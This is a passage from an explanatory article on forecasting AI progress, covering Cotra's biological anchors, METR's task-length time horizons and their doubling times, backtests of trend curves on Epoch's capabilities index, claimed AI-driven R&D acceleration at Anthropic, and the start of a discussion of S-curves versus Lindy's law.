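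The comparison is also a little unfair to her. She expected compute to grow quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, and the 1.9 in the table applies only to the slower period. Her spreadsheet begins in 2025 with a $1 billion training run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶, so her starting point was about right, but it is too early to say how wrong she was about the slowdown. Crox's figure of 3.6 is lower than the fivefold growth in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, perhaps because he took companies' plans into account.

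Faster growth has a similar effect on Davidson's model. Rerunning it with growth of about twelvefold a year moves the date at which AI can do all the work in the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Assuming as well that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research brings the date forward another six years, to late 2028. Unlike the growth rate, which is based on measurements, the 2.5% figure is little more than a guess.

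### Are the anchors arbitrary?

Many critics reject the comparison with the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out in 2021 that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. He argued that machines and brains use computation so differently that the amount used by one can't be used to estimate the amount needed by the other. The evolution anchor is easy to criticize on these grounds because its total depends mostly on how many tiny worms were alive at once.

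Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. For instance, it would be surprising if engineers needed more computation than all of evolution used. Alexander adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so using the medium horizon alone would barely change the result. The probabilities support this, since the anchors below the medium horizon total 35% and adding the medium horizon brings the total to 65%, which places the median within it.

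This shows that using the worms did little harm, but it doesn't show that the medium horizon was right. The limits were also easy to set because they are so far apart. The medians run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the full distribution covers more than 20 powers of ten. Cotra put most of her work into that distribution and relatively little into the growth rates, for which she used one estimate each.

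In hindsight, the growth rates deserved more attention. Getting from the lowest median to the highest takes 34 years if effective compute grows 2.4-fold a year, but less than 13 if it grows 10.7-fold. A forecaster who correctly predicted the faster rate could have been wrong about the brain by a factor of 1,000 and missed the date by only three years. This works only while growth lasts, and companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on training for long before they reach the limits of what they can afford.

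Effective compute has already passed the lifetime anchor, which is the lowest. If the largest runs at the start of 2026 used 10²⁶ operations, and efficiency had tripled every year since 2020, they were equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ operations with 2020 methods. That is seven times the lifetime median, but AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The lifetime anchor therefore looks too low, unless the models of 2026 have much larger effects once people have had time to use them. At Crox's growth rate, the largest runs would reach the short-horizon median in early 2028 and the medium-horizon median in 2031. If training runs go well past 10³¹ without producing a transformative model, forecasters will have reason to shift probability towards the higher anchors.

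## Extending the trend in task length

Any comparison with the brain depends on a guess about how much compute is enough. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, avoids that guess by measuring what models can already do. It ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, and plots that length against the model's release date. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line. The heuristic is to extend that line, assuming that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep doubling at a steady rate.

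*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), in which METR announced the method, gives a reason for using task length. AI agents seemed to have the skills for most single steps but had trouble stringing many together. If so, tasks with more steps should be harder for them, and the time a task takes a person roughly indicates how many steps it has.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The longest task takes 30 hours. The method has four steps:

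1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale. For times of one hour and four hours, it is two hours.
2. Each AI model gets tools for running programs and attempts every task about eight times. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
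3. For each model, METR fits an S-curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the model's 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve. It is the same curve that Epoch AI uses for benchmark scores, except that the difficulty of a task comes from a stopwatch.

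OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, has a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If o3's is five times shorter, it is 22 minutes. In that case, β is the log-odds of 80% divided by ln 5, or 1.39 / 1.61 = 0.86, and the curve gives o3 a 90% chance of success on the nine-minute simulation bug and a 22% chance on the eight-hour trading program.

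A 50% horizon of two hours refers to the time people need for a task, not the time the model spends on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's live results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% is also an average across tasks, so a model's success rate on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

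The people whose times set the task lengths are also new to the code. When METR tried its method on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI results matched the contractors' times better. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new freelancer than for someone who already knows the code.

### Three estimates of the doubling time

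GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. The 110-minute horizon of o3 is 3,300 times as long, which works out to between 11 and 12 doublings in a little over six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through 12 leading models and got a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). They noted that progress might have been faster since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

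In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. It measured 14 models again. Five of them show how the estimates changed (50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals):

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
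| o3 (April 2025) | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Every new figure lies inside the old interval, but the figures for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which makes the trend line steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, or 4.3 months. The models hadn't changed, so the difference came mostly from the choice of tasks and from chance. METR said it had updated the tasks without a rigid rule for selecting them.

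METR then added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The latest estimate, about 3.6 months, is based on this expanded set of tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

| Estimate | Models included | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth in a year |
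|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2025 | Since 2019 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Longer tasks, November 2026 | Recent trend | About 110 days | 10-fold |

The models of 2024 and 2025 clearly improved faster than earlier ones, which explains part of the fall from seven months to four and then to 3.6. But the January release contained three rates, depending on the starting year, and the November figure lies between the two faster ones. The November figure therefore confirms that the pace since 2023 has been much quicker than the long-run average, but it isn't good evidence of a further speed-up during 2026.

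### Scoring the forecasts for the end of 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record for task length at the end of November 2025. METR first estimated its task length at 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Rounding this to five hours and projecting 13 months ahead, to December 2026, gives 18 hours if task length doubles every seven months, 41 hours if it doubles every 4.3 months, and 61 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months.

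The forecast of 61 hours uses a rate that METR estimated a year later, so nobody could have made that forecast at the time. The 89-day rate was already available in January, and it gives 110 hours. The same release therefore supported forecasts from about 20 to 110 hours, depending on how many years of history the forecaster counted.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, made her forecast on 14 January 2026. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the long-run trend implied a task length of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th percentile was 40.

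Cotra retracted the forecast seven weeks later. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. By her count, METR's collection had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the new model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She no longer thought it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

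Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Over that period, the seven-month line predicts a rise to about six hours and the 3.6-month line to about eight, so every version of the rule fell short of the 12-hour estimate. But the miss was less than one doubling, and all the predictions were within the interval for Opus 4.6, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 12-hour estimate was therefore a fairly weak reason to abandon a forecast. Cotra said she didn't take the number literally and gave more weight to the long tasks the model had solved, and to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

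Extrapolations at 80% reliability were also too low. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, a much larger drop from its 50% horizon than usual. Three doublings would give 3.7 hours by December 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in the first half of 2026, according to Ramez Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so not all of the increase is progress.

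For the newest models, Naam reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Todd used an Anthropic capability index to infer that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This appears to be a 50% horizon, since Naam's comparisons imply about nine hours at 80%. It is an inference from other tests and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. METR's own rate of 3.6 months would put the figure nearer 61 hours if it held for the whole period. The next table scores the forecasts against both, in doublings:

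| Forecast for December 2026 | Hours | Error if the answer is 35 hours | Error if the answer is 61 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling | 18 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Cotra's median, January | 24 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| 4.3-month doubling | 41 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Cotra's guess, March | Over 100 | At least +1.5 | At least +0.7 |
| 89-day doubling | 110 | +1.7 | +0.9 |

The line through models since 2023 comes closest in both cases. The seven-month line was too slow, and Cotra's January median was too low because she stayed near this long-run trend. But 35 hours is within the range she gave in January and well short of her March guess, so her January forecast may turn out to be better.

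Forecasters can also overreact to signs of acceleration. Early in 2025, Greenblatt thought there were reasonably good arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would lead to an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short.

### Why the newest figures are the least certain

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds half the time to estimate that length. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's collection of tasks saturates differently from an ordinary benchmark. Once a model solves most of the hardest tasks, the data no longer set an upper limit on its horizon, and the confidence interval widens.

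The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 13 months of progress, as long as the forecast period above. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from the figure he was using, about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

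Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive to calibrate. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month off to do it. METR has therefore relied on estimates for most long tasks, and had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the human times across all 228 tasks are expert estimates, so estimates are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for current models.

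The measured times have problems too. Only 286 of the original 558 attempts by people on the longer sets of tasks succeeded, and METR counts only the successes. If one programmer finishes in six hours and another gives up after ten, the recorded time is six. Nathan Witkin also objects, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, works out how much these problems matter. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the recorded times are all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

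An error that affects every task equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves any predicted date by four or five months at recent rates. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule one out. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best programmers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, so the newest models' estimated horizons are too low and the true doubling time is shorter than the estimate.

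A doubling in task length may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate, rather than assume, how a task's difficulty rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did.

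This could make the growth since 2023 look faster than it was, because GPT-4 started at about four minutes and its successors still had to pass through the range where gains were easy. But it can't explain all of the growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, based on two uncertain measurements.

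The measure may stop making sense for tasks longer than a few weeks. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task. Cotra points out that most projects lasting months can be split up, and that teams routinely do so. If an AI can reliably complete 80-hour pieces, a group of AIs that keep good records might complete a project of almost any size, in which case the horizon would jump. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Either way, METR will find fewer and fewer tasks that are both very long and hard to split.

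### A sceptic who changed his mind

Cole Wyeth attacked the popular reading of the graph in a 2025 LessWrong post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*. He approved of METR's work but thought people were wrong to use it to justify a belief in human-level AI before 2030. He objected that the line had few points, that it wouldn't reach human-level AI by 2030 even if it stayed straight, and that it joined two different kinds of model.

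Wyeth's second objection was mostly a calculation from METR's extrapolation, which gave a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. He argued that an important new idea takes a person at least a month and perhaps as long as a PhD, so the trend implied human-level AI between about mid-2030 and 2040. Some readers replied that AI would speed up its own development and make the trend steeper. Wyeth answered that programmers had been using AI since 2023, so the trend should already include any such effect.

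On the third, he noted that ordinary language models seemed to have stalled around 2023 at tasks of a few minutes, and that reasoning models had produced the later gains. Chess and Go programs also search for answers, and including them would have flattened METR's line. A reader pointed out that two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not reasoning models, had reached 18 and 28 minutes, compared with nine for GPT-4o.

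Wyeth said that new insights from language models would change his mind, and so would METR's results holding up. In 2026 he added a note to the top of the post saying that he seemed to have been wrong.

His arithmetic was correct for a seven-month doubling time, but the result no longer held once the rate changed. A horizon that starts at five hours in November 2025 reaches 167 hours around October 2028 if it doubles every seven months, September 2027 if it doubles every 4.3 months, and May 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months. If a PhD takes 8,000 hours, the horizon reaches that length in early 2032, late 2029 and early 2029 at the same three rates. Even the slowest rate gives a date near the beginning of Wyeth's range, although a long horizon on software tasks is not the same as human-level AI.

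His complaint about the number of points has held up better. METR has since added more models to the graph, but they are tested on the same tasks and so share the same errors. The points needed to determine the current rate also have the widest intervals.

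## Testing curves on data they have not seen

Anyone who extends a trend has to choose how many years of history to use and whether to draw a straight line or a curve. A backtest helps with both choices. The forecaster hides all the data after some past date, fits each candidate line or curve to the earlier data, and compares its predictions with the hidden data.

Holding out some of the data matters because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly. Suppose the best model scores 100 on some index in the first year, 110 in the second and 123 in the third. The true trend is 10 points a year, and the third score was three points above it by luck. The best straight line misses all three scores slightly and predicts 134 for the fourth year. A quadratic curve passes exactly through all three and predicts 139. If the fourth score is 130, the line is off by 4 points and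 the quadratic by 9.

Published comparisons often rely only on how well each curve fits past data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compared an S-curve with METR's exponential on the data used to fit them, and acknowledged that this wasn't rigorous because the S-curve had more adjustable parameters. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning, fitted two curves to past time horizons. An exponential explained 87% of the variation and a hyperbola 82%. The fits are close, but only the hyperbola reaches infinity on a particular date, and that date was very sensitive to noise when the study resampled its data.

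### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A backtest needs scores that cover several years, but most benchmarks saturate too soon to provide them, so Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one index. Their method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together, even if the students answered different questions. They model scores on each benchmark with an S-curve, in which the log-odds of a score equal the benchmark's steepness times the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

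GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On an imaginary hard benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a steepness of 4, it predicts 3% for GPT-4 and 65% for GPT-5. The predicted difference between the two models is therefore 10 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 62 on the hard one.

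Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores of 179 models, using a program that searched for the values that best reproduced those scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. If a third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one, its capability is two units above the old model's and two units below the new model's, so the new model is four units ahead of the old one.

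The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them by fixing the difficulty and steepness of one benchmark. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150.

A single index misses some of a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Estimates for the hardest benchmarks are also uncertain, because few models have scored well on them. Deliberate tuning to popular tests seems to be a smaller problem. Models looked only 0.12 units better on benchmarks that developers publicise than on others, which is less than three months of progress and could easily be chance.

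### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI used this index in April 2026 to test whether progress had sped up. It also used METR's time horizons, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On each measure it compared eight curves, in which t is the number of years since the first data point:

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate of progress |
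|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Stays the same |
| Two lines | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning and non-reasoning models | Can differ between the two kinds of model, with a jump between them |
| Line with an optional bend | a + bt, with at most one change of slope | Changes once, if at all |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
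| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizons before fitting the curves, so for that measure a single line means a constant doubling time, and an exponential means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

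The test used an expanding window. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added the next model to the training data, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the series. The main score was the root mean square error over the following six months, a period Epoch AI chose in advance. This measure squares the errors before averaging them, so large errors count for more. Errors of 2, 2 and 8 points have an average of 4 but a root mean square of 4.9.

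On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the two separate lines did best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single line did best, and there was no sign of acceleration. Models there get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. However, WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

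These results held up when Epoch AI counted only record-setting models, and when it counted only the main numbered releases from three developers. It also filled in daily values so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress, and removed data points to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. On any one measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the two lines. The evidence for a speed-up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. Curves that are hard to distinguish over six months can differ greatly after five years.

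Epoch AI also had the benefit of hindsight when it included the two lines in 2026, after reasoning models had arrived. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have drawn the second line, and METR had not yet published any time horizons. The data contain only one clear change of this kind, so repeating the test every month mostly measures the same event again. The study is good evidence that the pace changed and that the change spread across mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but it doesn't show that a forecaster could have picked the winning curve beforehand.

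### What a single line missed

A simpler backtest shows roughly how a forecaster would have done at the time. Ho and colleagues extended a straight line from the start of September 2024, which slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose the date to be as unfavourable as possible, since reasoning models appeared just afterwards and set every later record. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 made the underestimate larger by lowering the estimated pace from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. METR's trend since 2019 is similarly slower than its trend since 2023.

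Ho and colleagues fitted a line that could change slope once, and its slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 index units a year in the spring of 2024. They also fitted a formula that converts index units into time horizons. The formula implies that horizons grow 3.7-fold a year at the earlier rate and 12.7-fold at the later one. A forecaster who kept extending the earlier line would have underestimated the horizon by almost two doublings after a year. A line through all the data since 2023 gives 7.6-fold growth a year, which is closer but still too low.

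The bend comes several months before the first reasoning models, which doesn't fit well with the usual explanation that they caused it. Better ordinary models may have contributed, or the program's estimated date may be slightly too early, an easy error with so few record-setting models.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon their method would detect such a change. With a moderate amount of noise, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, which suggests that a forecaster could have suspected a change by the end of 2024. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed. If 20 of every 100 periods contained a real doubling and the method detected all of them, it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so most of its alarms would be wrong.

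Even with scores up to late 2025, the pace in the real data had risen by a factor of 1.95, just under the twofold threshold for an alarm. Kwa and colleagues had already pointed to a possible speed-up in their time-horizon paper of March 2025, about six months after the first reasoning models. From then on, forecasters had roughly enough evidence to give the faster rate some weight, but not enough to abandon the slower one.

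### Beating a simple baseline

Video games have much longer histories of record-breaking than machine learning does. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) studied speedrunners, players who compete to finish a game in the shortest time. In 25 categories of game, successive improvements to the record shrank roughly as a power law. With an exponent of −1, for example, the tenth improvement would be a tenth the size of the first. A model based on this pattern predicted new records significantly better than a forecast of no improvement.

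The same idea was harder to test on machine learning, where even the longest-running benchmarks had only about a dozen improvements. The model again beat the forecast of no improvement, which is a weak baseline for records, but there wasn't enough data to establish a power law.

Its estimate for sudden jumps is more useful. If the power law holds, about one improvement in 50 should be more than ten times as large as the recent ones. Someone who follows ten benchmarks, each with five new records a year, should expect roughly one such jump a year, so one startling result on one benchmark is weak evidence that the whole field has sped up. Reasoning models were stronger evidence because progress sped up on several measures at once and the faster pace continued.

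Thomas and colleagues tested five time-series methods in October 2026. The methods also beat a simple baseline that repeats the latest monthly score, though only for a fixed model facing newer questions. They included extending a straight line, exponential smoothing (a weighted average in which older scores count for less) and Chronos-2, a neural network trained to forecast many kinds of series. The tests covered 19 open models and 12 sets of dated material, including news, patents and medical papers.

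Old scores quickly became less useful for forecasting. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using a year-old score instead of last month's more than doubled the error. Scores drifted in different directions depending on the task. As the material got newer, GPT-5.6 improved on questions about the news but got worse at predicting scientific citations. These results support giving recent data extra weight, but only where change is gradual. A new generation of models can shift scores abruptly, and these tests don't show that smoothing would predict such a shift.

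### Has progress at Anthropic doubled in speed?

The largest recent claim of a change in pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which adds private benchmarks. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

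That interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for all the uncertainty about what they measure. METR estimates that the underlying pace on well-specified tasks has about doubled, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the speed-up, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes the first year of reasoning models, so their arrival alone can't explain the new acceleration.

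Unreleased models make a large difference. Anthropic's earlier figure, from the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer internal models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out because their scores show no pause.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and its rough, very uncertain estimate of that share is 80%. If the contributions are additive, progress without that help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before the acceleration. METR also thinks other causes contributed a lot in late 2025.

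Anthropic gave a different explanation for Mythos, one of the largest early gains. In April 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Mythos #3*, the company was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research, because the AI models of the time had given little help. Mythos was also larger than its predecessors. Ramez Naam argued that the apparent break came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI on the index, and that the industry as a whole had not accelerated. Ryan Greenblatt disputed Naam's analysis. Mowshowitz accepted the comparison between companies but thought a forecast for Claude should still use Claude's own history.

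Naam's argument deserves some weight because Claude models have had an unusual mix of strengths. If Anthropic improved its models in their weakest subjects, its index would rise quickly while the best score in the industry hardly moved. But catching up explains one jump better than it explains a series of unreleased models that continue the faster trend, and Naam made his argument before those results.

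The size of the effect on researchers is another reason for caution. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster they would have to be:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute is fixed, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
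3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the pace for several months might therefore require a factor of about ten.

Anthropic's employees reported a 12-fold productivity gain in informal polls, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. METR treats those polls as very weak evidence, since staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. Anyone who doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive has reason to think that AI explains less of the acceleration, or that experiments matter less, than Cotra assumed.

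Outsiders can't determine the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised the company's own analysis within weeks. The cause matters to a forecaster because help from AI may keep growing as the models improve, whereas the benefit of learning to train a larger model may come only once.

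### Too few connected measurements

Many forecasts combine two data series, for instance by predicting training compute and then converting it into time horizons. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked how much public data supports such combinations. He recorded a selection of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

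The gaps are systematic. All 35 open-weight systems had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. A forecaster who fits a line through the seven systems with both figures is relying mostly on older models from companies that disclosed enough for an estimate, and can't separate the effect of compute from that of better data or methods.

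New versions of a test create a similar problem. Costa compared the old and new METR scales using seven systems measured on both. One doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Four doublings on the old scale could then be 4.1 to 5.6 on the new one. At 4.3 months per doubling, that range spans about six months of progress, not counting uncertainty about the future. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between the scales would take about 31 systems measured on both, if their measurements were as noisy and as spread out as those of these seven. Fewer could be enough if they were chosen to cover the whole range of ability.

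He had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, for only six systems. A gain on MMLU matched a gain of almost the same size on MMLU-Pro when measured in log-odds, but one about 1.3 times as large in percentage points. A forecaster who joins the two series of scores has to choose a scale, and six systems are too few to show whether the choice is right.

Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's collection, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, so they aren't independent confirmations of a trend. Costa thinks a forecast that gives a date should name the version of the test it depends on and include the uncertainty in every link between one series and the next. He doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible.

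## How long a trend can be expected to last

A backtest can show which curve best predicted the last six months, but forecasting 2030 also requires guessing when the trend will end. Two popular rules for this conflict. One is that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid, so the present pace can't continue. The other, Lindy's law, is that a trend whose causes nobody understands will probably last about as long again as it already has. Scott Alexander compared the two in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) and sided with Lindy's law.

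### Why an early S-curve looks like an exponential

Alexander accepts that the first rule is true. An epidemic grows exponentially while almost everyone can still catch the disease, and slows down as it runs out of people to infect. His complaint is that the rule gives no date, and the early data can't supply one. The standard S-curve obeys the equation

y = E × (1 − y / L)

where y is the height of the curve, L is its ceiling and E is the exponential that it started out as. The curve therefore falls short of the exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling that it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% too low, and at half the ceiling it is 50% too low.

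Suppose a time horizon is now about five hours and has been doubling every four months. These three curves have the same early growth but different ceilings:

| | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 37.5 minutes | 37.5 minutes | 37.3 minutes |
| Now | 5.0 hours | 5.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| In one year | 40 hours | 38 hours | 29 hours |
| In two years | 320 hours | 242 hours | 76 hours |
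| In three years | 2,560 hours | 719 hours | 96 hours |

The curves' present values differ by at most 5%, whereas METR's interval for a five-hour model runs from about three to 12 hours, so no statistical method could tell the curves apart today. METR cites this as a reason not to fit S-curves to its data, since small changes in the early points produce large changes in the estimated ceiling. It also sees no sign of a slowdown. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the January 2026 figures, found that four reasonable models fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

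### Deriving Lindy's law

Alexander introduces the law with two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and one that last erupted ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect the second to erupt much sooner, because it would be a remarkable coincidence to arrive at the first in the last hour of a 100,000-year wait.

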